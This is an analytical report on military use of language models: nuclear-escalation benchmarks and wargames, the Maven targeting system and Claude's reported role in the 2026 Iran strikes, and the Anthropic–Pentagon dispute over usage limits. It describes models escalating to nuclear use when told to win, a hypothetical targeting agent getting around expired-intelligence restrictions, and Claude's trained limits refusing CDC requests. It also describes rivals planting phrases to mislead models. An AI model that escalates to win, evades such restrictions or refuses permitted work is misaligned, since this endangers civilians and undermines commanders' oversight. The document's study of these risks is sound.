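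The nuclear benchmark is entirely in English, and Touchent's experiments suggest that language can affect whether a model launches. In the game where a launch guaranteed victory, Claude Sonnet 4.6, when already winning, launched in 40 percent of the English runs and none of the Japanese runs. Telling the model to write out all its analysis in English raised the rate in the English runs to 93 percent. A staff officer hoping for more careful advice could easily add such an instruction.

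Switching from English to another language could make a model more or less cautious. Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in 53 percent of the English runs, 13 percent of the Japanese runs, and every French and Portuguese run. Two allies could therefore ask the same model the same question in their own languages and receive opposite advice. Each figure comes from only 30 runs. Claude translated the questions, and subtle differences in the translations may have contributed to the results. Those differences can't explain the whole effect, because Claude also became more cautious when it received the English text and had to reason in Japanese.

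In the English runs where Claude was already winning, Touchent found that it launched in 1 of the 13 cases where its written reasoning used words such as "civilians" or "genocide", and in 11 of the 17 where it did not. The question contained no such words. This pattern may help explain why Claude held back, but Touchent points out that it does not prove that the words caused the restraint, since a model produces its reasoning and its decision together.

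In the nuclear benchmark, adding the sentences about an existential threat and a strategic nuclear strike significantly raised the rate of nuclear answers for three of the eight models. DeepSeek's rate rose by 8.3 percentage points, GPT-5.2's by 4.2 and GLM's by 4.1. The version with a tactical strike significantly changed only DeepSeek's rate, which rose by 5.4 points. Because the researchers always added the two sentences together, they can't tell which one mattered.

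The country receiving the advice mattered more than the added sentences, as Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) emphasises, but North Korea accounts for much of the difference between countries. Without it, the gap between the highest and lowest countries falls from more than 21 points to about 10, which is not much larger than the effect of the added sentences on DeepSeek.

If a sentence can make a model more aggressive, another might make it calmer. Elbaum and Panter, both of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, tried this on the small model Mistral-7B in the eight-country game. They compared five changes with the standard set-up:

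| Change | Fall in average escalation score |
|---|---|
| Temperature cut from 1 to 0.5 | 38% |
| Temperature cut from 1 to 0.01 | 48% |
| A 50-word summary of research on escalation | 8% |
| A request to plan for both goals and risks | 28% |
| A request to think about ways to de-escalate | 57% |

Telling the model about escalation did much less than asking it to think about avoiding escalation. The low temperature and the request to de-escalate each reduced violent actions by more than 80 percent. The request also eliminated nuclear attacks, but these were already rare. The standard set-up averaged 0.08 nuclear actions per country per game, or about six across all ten games. If most of those came from a single game, the fall to zero could be due to chance.

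The temperature result may not carry over to other models, because a low temperature makes a model choose its likeliest answer more often, whatever that answer is. If a model chooses between two options, and p is the probability of a nuclear threat at a temperature of 1, the probability at temperature T is:

p^(1/T) ÷ [p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)]

This calculation is a simplification, because real models choose one word at a time. If the chance of a nuclear threat starts at 20 percent, halving the temperature reduces it to about 6 percent, and a temperature near zero practically eliminates it. If the chance starts at 60 percent, the same changes raise it to 69 percent and then to almost 100. Mistral-7B probably became less violent at lower temperatures because its violent choices were usually not its most likely ones. Taking the most common of five answers would have a similar effect to lowering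 the temperature.

Elbaum and Panter want users to be able to steer a model's advice towards their own aims. They do not want models to avoid all escalation, since some may serve a country's interests. Letting users steer the advice is reasonable if they have sound judgement, but it makes the model less useful as a check on them. A leader who has decided to threaten nuclear use could write instructions that make the model agree, and the staff might then mistake its answer for an independent opinion.

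### Why nuclear use is rare here and common in the games

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these tests, with very different results:

| Test | GPT-5.2's task | How often it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear benchmark | Recommend one of five actions | Under 0.01% of answers |
| Payne's games | Lead a country for many turns, with territory deciding the winner | Up to 9 of 14 games |
| Touchent's game | Make the last move, with a launch guaranteeing victory | 93–100% of runs |

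Part of the contrast arises because one test counts answers and another counts whole games. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. A player with a 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would have a 28 percent chance of using them at least once in a game of that length. But this explains almost none of the gap for GPT-5.2, which would use nuclear weapons in fewer than 1 in 600 such games if it did so at its benchmark rate.

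The goal probably matters more. In both games, GPT-5.2 had to win, while the benchmark gave it no score to improve. League and Dawson found the same contrast in their wargame. In the first version, two AI-run countries set their own aims and avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. They avoided war again in the second version, when the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. In the third, that side also had orders to settle the border dispute on its own terms, and nuclear weapons were used. League and Dawson suggest that a game's objectives, rather than a fixed tendency in the model, may cause escalation. They ran each version only a few times and acknowledge that they can't yet tell these explanations apart.

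A crisis can also build up over the course of a game. An opponent responds to each threat, earlier bluffs affect later forecasts, and a deadline can make waiting look like defeat. The benchmark has none of this because it describes one moment and requires one answer. Its options go straight from threatening nuclear force to using it, while Payne's players had several levels of nuclear attack, and accidents could push them to a higher level.

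The benchmark is the better guide to how a chatbot will behave when a staff officer asks it to compare a few courses of action. It tests the model in that advisory role, and its results on inconsistency apply to any office where different people ask similar questions. The games are more relevant to software that receives a commander's objective and works towards it over many steps. Such software could show the inconsistency found in the benchmark while also being under the pressure to win that made GPT-5.2 so aggressive.

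None of these tests measured how the advice changes a person's decisions. Researchers could run a simulated crisis over several days, let only some of the officers consult a model, and compare the two groups' decisions. Jensen and colleagues call for research on how people use such advice, and for tests of the complete systems that organisations install. The documents, tools and standing instructions in those systems could also change a model's answers.

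## Claude and the Maven targeting system in the 2026 Iran campaign

The United States already uses a language model inside a larger system for planning attacks. Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon, combines the model with live military data and tools for ordering a strike. American forces used the system with Anthropic's Claude in Operation Epic Fury, the air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Civilians also use Claude, to write emails and computer code. The Pentagon has since begun replacing Claude because of a dispute with Anthropic over limits on its use.

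### What Maven does and what Claude added

The system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to search drone footage. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the version at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. All US combatant commands now use Maven, and Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that it is also used for supply chains and budgets.

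Maven shows the user a map. Computer-vision models search satellite images and drone video, and draw a yellow box around anything that might be a target. When the user selects a box, the software ranks the available weapons and aircraft by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then order the attack and watch the result on the same screen. The ICRC study warned that combining steps like these could reduce a person's role to accepting or rejecting a finished plan.

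A language model lets users ask for information in ordinary English and summarises the documents they upload. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the agency that analyses US satellite imagery, said language models could also find patterns in thousands of detections and help analysts interpret an adversary's intent.

According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, commanders can also ask the combined system for a list of, say, radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by importance. After an attack, it can process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

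### What officials have confirmed

Much of the public account of Claude's role in Iran comes from anonymous sources. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) drew on more than a dozen of them. Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) relied on former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign.

| Statement | Who made it |
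|---|---|
| AI tools sift data in seconds, but people decide what to shoot and when | Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, on the record |
| Maven finds targets, suggests how to attack them and starts the attack | Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, on the record |
| Maven suggested targets in Iran, gave their coordinates and ranked them | Unnamed sources in the Washington Post |
| Maven and Claude together turned weeks of planning into real-time operations | Two unnamed people in the Washington Post |
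| Claude scans and summarises relevant documents | Albergotti, who names no source for this |

None of these official statements describes Claude's role. Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, came closer when he said the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" for AI on its classified networks. Anthropic's lawsuit against the government mentions the use of its tools in the Iran attack, but cites press reports, so it is not independent confirmation. There is good evidence that Claude was part of Maven during the campaign, but much weaker evidence about how many targets it proposed, if any.

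Under normal American practice, people have several chances to stop a strike. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of possible targets and assigns each one to an office that must keep its entry up to date. Before a strike, staff nominate the target, legal advisers review it, and a commander, usually a three-star general or admiral, approves it. Albergotti adds that reviewers normally look at a planned target again in the last 24 to 48 hours and can ask for a computer comparison of old and new satellite images. These accounts do not show that staff carried out every step for every target in Iran.

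### Where the strike figures come from

CSIS writes that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Citing a Washington Post report of 4 March, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" about 1,000 targets. This is a stronger claim, because generating a target means proposing what to strike, while software can help with a strike just by matching an aircraft to a building that somebody chose years ago.

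Many of the first day's targets had probably been chosen long before the attack. The United States had been planning for a possible war with Iran for decades, and the Israeli army has said that the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites. American planners added hundreds more in the last weeks before the attack. The first day's total is therefore weak evidence of how fast Maven can find new targets.

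The figure of 13,000 is easier to trace, to a White House announcement on 8 April that US forces had struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. Stanley later repeated the figure at a conference and credited Maven with a role in all of them, Breaking Defense reported. Kane and Chaudhry call these 13,000 strikes, but one target can be struck more than once. By 11 March, Israel had carried out more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets. At the same ratio, 13,000 American targets would have taken about 23,000 strikes.

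Central Command hit an average of 342 targets a day. It had hit 5,500 by 11 March, the twelfth day of the campaign, so the average fell from about 460 a day in that period to about 290 afterwards.

Claude's contribution to this speed is unknown. CSIS says the first day's total was ten times what was possible before Maven. It also cites an unnamed official who told the journalist Katrina Manson that computer vision made targeting ten times faster and language models made it five times faster again. If both claims are right, computer vision alone could explain the first day's increase.

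### How much time reviewers had

At 1,000 targets a day, one comes up every 86 seconds. The time available for each depends on how many people share the work, which the Pentagon has not published for Iran. CSIS quotes an assessment of US Army exercises in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 staff from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The table uses both staff sizes and one in between. It assumes each person reviews targets for 12 hours a day and only one person looks at each target, except in the first row, where a commander works for 16 hours and approves every target alone.

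| Reviewers | Time per target at 1,000 a day | Time per target at 342 a day |
|---|---|---|
| One commander | 58 seconds | 2.8 minutes |
| 20 people | 14 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 200 people | 2.4 hours | 7 hours |
| 2,000 people | 24 hours | 70 hours |

Fourteen minutes is far more than the 20 seconds an Israeli officer described spending on each junior suspect flagged by Lavender. But if an analyst, a weapons planner and a lawyer in the 20-person cell must each review every target, each has less than five minutes per target. The commander has the least time, though in practice several commanders could share the approvals or give them before the war.

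Reviewing a target early helps only if the facts about it stay the same until the strike. If staff had spent half an hour checking each of the first 1,000 targets against new satellite images in the two days before the war, the work would have taken 500 hours, or 21 people working 12-hour days. The Pentagon could have found 21 more analysts without difficulty. A fast campaign makes hurried reviews more likely, but on these assumptions American commanders could have rechecked all 1,000 targets and still struck them in a day.

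### The school in Minab

About an hour into the war, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. The building had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base. Satellite images show that a wall had separated it from the base since 2015, and Google Earth shows an outdoor play area from 2017.

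Two people briefed on the military's preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had worked out the coordinates for the Minab school strike from old DIA data (*US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*). In July, Zachary Cohen's CNN article *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* reported that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence about possible targets was badly out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the warnings were in the Pentagon's target-development platform. According to The Decoder, the military also missed a note saying that the site was a school.

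If these reports are right, the Pentagon already had the information it needed to avoid the strike. Even a better model would have treated the building as part of a base if it had relied on the old entry. Shanahan, who led the Pentagon's early AI work, told the Washington Post that "feeding current and accurate data into your model is your biggest challenge".

There is no public evidence that Claude chose the school. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compiled and checked the target lists. A former senior defence official said it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a list. Klare, however, cites a preliminary Central Command assessment that the school had entered an "AI-generated target list" without adequate human supervision. Klare also calls AI's role unclear,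 and CNN and Washington Post accounts of the preliminary findings point to old data.

AI could have contributed without choosing the school. Maven may have given an old entry a high priority, or the operation's speed may have encouraged commanders to skip the warnings. No public evidence supports either possibility, and commanders also rushed in wars before AI. The Washington Post's sources do not agree on what the planners thought they were hitting. One said the planners had identified the building as a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot in the same area.

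The full investigation might settle this. An officer from outside Central Command submitted findings in April, but the command did not release them. A US official told Cohen the delay was due to failures that went back years and needed more examination. Cohen's other sources said the intelligence review that the DIA almost always carries out after a notable strike had not begun by early July. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported growing pressure from Congress that month. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the findings would not be published until after the November elections. The Pentagon does not appear to have published them since.

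Albergotti argues that AI might have prevented the disaster, since an internet search or a careful comparison of satellite images would have revealed the school. Some targeting experts want software to check every target against public maps. If 5 of 1,000 planned targets were civilian sites, and such a check found 4 of them but wrongly flagged 10 percent of the other 995, reviewers would receive about 104 flags. At half an hour each, five people could review them in a day, a small effort to spare four civilian sites. But about 25 of every 26 flags would be false, and commanders who had already bypassed one set of warnings might well bypass these too.

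### Thirty days to adopt a new model

The Pentagon released its *AI Acceleration Strategy* in January 2026, before the war. According to Kane and Chaudhry, it requires the department to adopt frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI models, within 30 days of their release. It also created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive rules on testing, contracting and hiring unless they are set by statute.

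President Trump's National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), signed on 5 June, replaced a Biden-era memorandum on AI in national security. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first". One of NSPM-11's four pillars is assurance, which means making sure that AI is reliable, controllable and lawful. Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum names no office and provides no money for this work, yet calls for new models within a month.

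The older approach to testing suited software that did one job and stayed the same, such as an image classifier, which testers could examine once and approve for years. A language model does many jobs, and its developer may release a new version within months. The Pentagon also has more developers to deal with, since on 1 May it raised the number of frontier AI companies cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight.

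By a rough calculation, nine experts could test a model on one well-defined task in 30 days. As with false alarms, they would need about 3,000 error-free cases to show that a serious error is rarer than 1 in 1,000. If an expert needs half an hour to judge each answer, that is 1,500 hours of work, or about a month of 40-hour weeks for nine people. Testing 50 different tasks to the same standard would take about 440 people, and testing a second model would double that number. Automated scoring would greatly reduce the number of people needed for tasks with a known answer, such as finding a date in a document, but would help much less with judgements about an enemy's intentions.

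The department has reasons for speed beyond wanting the latest product. Cooper said that AI lets commanders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". In Iran, a commander who hits a missile launcher an hour sooner may prevent a launch that would kill people. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, said analysts once spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and only 3 percent analysing it. If software gathers the data, they could spend far longer on each target. Waiting for a new model also means relying longer on an older one that may make more mistakes. Kane and Chaudhry themselves think many of the rules the Pentagon removed were long overdue for removal.

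They complain that the department has not expanded its testing capacity at the same rate, and point out that it missed its own July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects. They also think that haste could defeat its own purpose, because troops will avoid a model if nobody can tell them when it fails. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* warns instead that troops could become so used to these tools in ordinary office work that they give up human consideration for speed.

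Kane and Chaudhry cite the HalluLens benchmark as evidence of unreliability. Frontier models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 percent of its short factual questions. The benchmark is a poor guide to Maven because it dates from 2025, so it covers older models, and because it tests recall from memory, while a Maven user can give the model the relevant document. The figures still show how much reliability varies with the task and the model, which supports the demand for separate tests. The Pentagon could answer most of this criticism by publishing results for the tasks its staff give to language models.

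In October, Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a bill that would require oversight of models already in use. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that it would mainly cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million. They would have to disclose who has access to their models, past cases in which a model evaded safeguards, and actions a model took without being asked. They would have 72 hours to report a security incident, such as the theft of a model, and seven days to report a serious flaw or worrying behaviour. At least every 90 days, they would have to certify that their information was still accurate.

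Gillibrand says the Pentagon is deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails", while Banks stresses theft and insider threats. The reporting rules reflect both concerns, and they would require companies to tell the Pentagon about faults that a 30-day test had missed. But because the rules apply to the companies, they would not make a military office update an old database entry or stop a commander from ignoring a warning.

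### Agents that propose targets

Newer tools include AI agents, models that do more than answer questions. They carry out a series of steps with other software, choosing each step based on the last. Tucker (2026) reported on one such tool in June in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*. In a Palantir example from March, drone sensors sent detections to an agent in Maven, and the agent recommended what to do next. The Decoder reports that the Pentagon announced an agentic AI initiative after the press described the flaws in its target databases.

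If a missile launcher leaves its shelter, an agent might confirm the detection, search for protected sites nearby, estimate the harm to civilians, find an available aircraft and write up three options. If each of these five steps is correct 98 percent of the time and the errors are independent, all five are correct about 90 percent of the time. The commander would see three neatly written options whether or not a step was wrong. To find an error, staff would need the evidence behind each step and time to read it.

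By planning in seconds, the agent could give staff time to check the plan while the aircraft flies, but only if commanders do not use the saved minutes to attack more targets. Experiments on automation bias also suggest that some officers would accept the first option even when it was wrong.

Safe targeting also depends on restrictions, such as a list of protected sites or a rule that someone must recheck old intelligence. An agent ordered to produce options quickly might try to get around an expired entry, much as senior commanders reportedly did before the strike on Minab.

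The Pentagon could test for this before deployment by putting expired entries in a simulated target list, removing some approvals, and counting how often the agent stops. The agent would have to be very reliable. If 100 of each day's 1,000 targets carried a warning and the agent ignored 1 percent of the warnings, it would miss about one a day.

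## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on use

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon, which his administration calls the Department of War, six months to phase it out. American forces were therefore still using Anthropic's model when the Iran campaign began the next day.

Anthropic's terms allowed defence customers to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and to attack computer networks, but the company ruled out fully autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans. Such limits are hard to draw for a dual-use model, because a model that can summarise a thousand customer complaints can also summarise a thousand citizens' private messages.

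### Two exclusions and "all lawful uses"

The dispute grew out of talks in autumn 2025 about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform that gives staff commercial models for unclassified work. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses", according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two exclusions.

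Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly technical. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet do this work reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a ruling on the dispute by the D.C. Circuit appeals court, describes the work as the model classifying an object as a military target, deciding that the conditions for attack are met and launching the strike.

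Anthropic's objection to surveillance was mainly about the law. Amodei wrote that AI makes possible forms of surveillance "that existing law was not written to address". For example, a rule that lets officials read public posts did little harm when they had time to read only a few. With a model, they could read everyone's posts and build a profile of each person without breaking the rule.

Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons. It still wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts. He later accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

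If both sides meant what they said, they disagreed about who could change the Pentagon's plans for 2026, and very little about the plans themselves. The Pentagon's clause would let it put Claude in an autonomous weapon as soon as its own policy allowed, whereas Anthropic's terms would require the Pentagon to renegotiate or find another model.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is DoD Directive 3000.09, which it revised in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban these weapons or require a human in the loop.

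That judgement can come well before the attack. A commander who sends a drone to search one valley for tanks for one hour might satisfy the directive, even though nobody approves each target. The directive also requires realistic testing, and senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment. Some human-supervised defensive systems, such as those that protect bases and ships from sudden missile attacks, are exempt from this approval. The deputy secretary can also waive the approval requirement when the military need is urgent.

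The directive is department policy rather than a statute, so a later secretary can rewrite it. A promise to use Claude only lawfully therefore does not guarantee that the present rules on autonomous weapons will stay. The directive also does not cover surveillance or decision support. When a model ranks targets and an officer then approves a strike, as reportedly happened with Maven in Iran, neither the directive nor Anthropic's exclusion applies. The most public argument about military AI was over uses that the Pentagon said it did not want. Decision support was not in dispute, although it was already influencing strikes.

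### The incoming missile

A conversation about a hypothetical nuclear attack made the dispute worse. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, a story by Washington Post journalists, gives conflicting accounts of the conversation. An unnamed defence official said the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, had asked Amodei whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an intercontinental missile heading for the United States. According to the official, Amodei replied in effect that the Pentagon could call and they would work it out. Anthropic called this account "patently false" and said it had agreed to let the Pentagon use Claude for missile defence.

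Michael later gave a sworn statement that differs from the defence official's account. In the passage quoted in Lin's order, he said Anthropic's leaders had stated on 4 December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call "in real time" to get an exception to one of the company's limits. The passage does not mention a missile, and the official had placed the missile conversation in January, so the two accounts may describe the same meeting or different ones. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had wanted any role in operations beyond its usage limits. Without a recording or minutes, outsiders can't tell whose account of what was said is correct.

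It is easier to assess the example itself, which combines four tasks:

| Task | What normally does it | What a language model could add | Do the exclusions apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the launch | Infrared satellites | Very little | No |
| Track the missile | Radars and software based on the laws of motion | Very little | No |
| Advise commanders | Officers with decision support | Summaries, draft messages, comparisons of options | No, if a person decides |
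| Fire an interceptor | Specialised fire-control software, with human approval | Very little | Possibly, if nobody approves the shot |

A language model is too slow and imprecise for most of this. An intercontinental missile travels at roughly 7 kilometres per second, so it would move 35 kilometres in the five seconds a model might take to answer. A more realistic role for a model is advising officers, such as by quickly searching for notice of a planned test launch or drafting a warning to allies. But it could also hallucinate a second launch, and officers would have only minutes to find the mistake.

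The last task is the only hard case for the contract. If Claude fired an interceptor on its own, this would closely match the appeals court's description of autonomous targeting. But a warhead has nobody aboard, so a lawyer could argue that shooting it down is not "lethal" autonomous warfare. The permission that Anthropic says it gave for missile defence would settle the matter if the contract spelled it out. (Retaliating with nuclear weapons is a separate decision, which Pentagon policy reserves for people.)

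The Pentagon is right that nobody should have to interpret a contract during an attack, even if the official's account is wrong. A missile from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive, and a five-minute call to a supplier would use up a sixth of that. But lawyers can deal with foreseeable emergencies in advance, and missile defence is among the most foreseeable, so the example is a better argument for a clear contract than for one without limits.

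### Whether Anthropic could switch Claude off

The software would have kept running even if the call had gone unanswered. In a memorandum of 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic replied in court that once it has delivered a model to classified systems, it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model or see what military users type. A deployed model also does not update itself, so Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before use.

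The government produced no evidence against this, and according to Lin's order, it had backed away from the claim by August. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can intervene when they detect harmful activity. Claude Gov, the government version, has only a monitor that records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot read.

Unlike an off switch, the limits that Anthropic trains into the model work without any connection to the company. The D.C. Circuit gave these limits considerable weight, noting that they had stopped Claude more than once from doing what government users asked. In the best-documented case, in 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin saw no sign that anyone had caused it maliciously. Anthropic could therefore be right that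 it had no off switch, and the Pentagon could still reasonably fear that Claude would refuse a request at a bad moment.

By the summer, the government was arguing that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model before delivery. Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge* that the government's lawyers told the court models are too "staggeringly enormous and opaque" to evaluate like hardware. Tests can find some hidden limits, but they are much more effective when testers know which subjects to try. Suppose a model refuses 1 in 10,000 military requests because of an undisclosed limit. Testers who tried 3,000 random military requests would have only a 26 percent chance of seeing a refusal. If they guessed the sensitive subject, and the model refused 1 in 10 requests about it, 30 requests on that subject would give them a 96 percent chance.

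This worry applies to every supplier. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its case against Anthropic in particular depended on whether it could trust the company.

### The designation and the lawsuits

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise, Hegseth said, he would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were inconsistent, because the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second implied that the Pentagon could not do without it.

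Amodei refused. After Trump's order, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from all commercial activity with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours. The formal letter reached Anthropic on 4 March. On the same day, Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about their draft contract.

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, and only the D.C. Circuit can review actions taken under one of them. Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation it was reviewing. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in wartime. Claude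 became much easier to replace after the Pentagon cleared eight AI companies for its most secret networks on 1 May.

The two courts then reached opposite conclusions:

| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct the law covers | "An adversary" who may sabotage or "subvert" a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "manipulate" a product |
| Is Anthropic a risk? | No, the evidence of possible sabotage is baseless | Yes, Claude might not perform as the Pentagon needs |
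| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Was the process fair? | No, Anthropic deserved a hearing first | Yes, it got prompt notice and a chance to respond |

The courts ruled differently partly because the laws are worded differently. One law refers to an adversary subverting a system, which is hard to apply to a company that openly enforces its contract, while the other covers "any person". The wording can't explain why the courts disagreed about the Pentagon's motives, because both were considering the same dispute.

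The D.C. Circuit and Lin also read one incident differently. The D.C. Circuit cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation, apparently the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. In Lin's account, an Anthropic executive raised a question with a software supplier, nobody recorded what the concern was, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection. Lin's order sets out the evidence in more detail. That evidence gives little support to the fear of sabotage, but better supports the fear that Claude might behave unpredictably, as any language model might.

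Judge Gregory Katsas, for the D.C. Circuit majority, held that the law was about what Anthropic does, "not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop "nefarious actors" who use deception. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the ruling could make ordinary licence terms risky for any contractor. CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in court, but its concern follows from the majority's reasoning, under which a company that tells the Pentagon about a restriction could now fall into the same legal category as a foreign spy who hides a flaw.

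On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided on the request by early December, so the exclusion it upheld remains in force. Lin struck down the other designation, and Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that observers expected the government to appeal.

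Even a complete court victory for Anthropic would not put Claude back on military networks. Lin stressed that the Pentagon may choose any supplier. Michael said in September that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models and that Maven had switched months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

### Relying on commercial models

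Michael said that, whatever the merits of the dispute, the Pentagon had made a mistake by being "solely reliant on one model", partly because a single supplier might fall behind its competitors in quality. The Pentagon now uses several models. Michael said Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either.

Having more suppliers makes losing one less damaging, but it doesn't make the Pentagon less dependent on commercial AI as a whole. One official told Vincent that staff must run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. Another complained that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home, because GenAI.mil didn't let users build agents or connect the model to an inbox. If the platform improves, offices will probably build more of their routines around it, and removing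 a model will be more disruptive than it was in 2026.

*Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a June presidential memorandum requires suppliers to get government approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on. This gives the Pentagon some protection against a sudden shutdown, but other countries have no such protection. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) discusses a directive from the same month that halted foreign use of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Indian developers lost access overnight. An allied army that built its planning around an American model would depend on Washington's permission as well as the company's.

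The Pentagon also knows little about the data used to train a commercial model. It can test the model's answers, but the supplier may treat the training data as a trade secret, and there is too much of it for anyone to read. If the model learned something false about an enemy, the Pentagon could therefore detect it only in the model's answers. During the D.C. Circuit hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

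Asking several models does not fully solve this problem. Developers train them on much of the same text, so the models can agree and still be wrong. If three models each misread an enemy exercise 5 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together about once in 8,000 cases. If a fifth of each model's errors come from a flaw all three share, they will be wrong together about once in 100 cases.

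Anyone who can pay for a commercial model, including a rival, can ask it a great many questions and train another model on the answers, a method called distillation. The copy may gain much of the original's skill, and some of its mistakes, at a fraction of the cost. Developers make copying easier still when they publish a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its answers. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military chatbot, ChatBIT, on an early version of Meta's Llama. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company had little means of enforcing the ban once the model was public.

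A rival might also test which phrases make a public model dismiss a report as a routine exercise, then put those phrases in messages it expects American intelligence to intercept. The trick might fail against a government version with different training, and the rival would have no safe way to check. But if it worked, it could simultaneously mislead every office that used the model.

### Who should set the limits

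The Pentagon's best argument is democratic accountability, since voters can remove a president and Congress can cut a defence budget, but neither can vote out the head of a software company. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer works for the America First Policy Institute and supported the government in court. The objection becomes stronger with more suppliers. If eight companies each had their own list of exclusions, an officer would have to check what each model was allowed to do. A future chief executive might also exclude something most voters want, such as help for an ally under attack.

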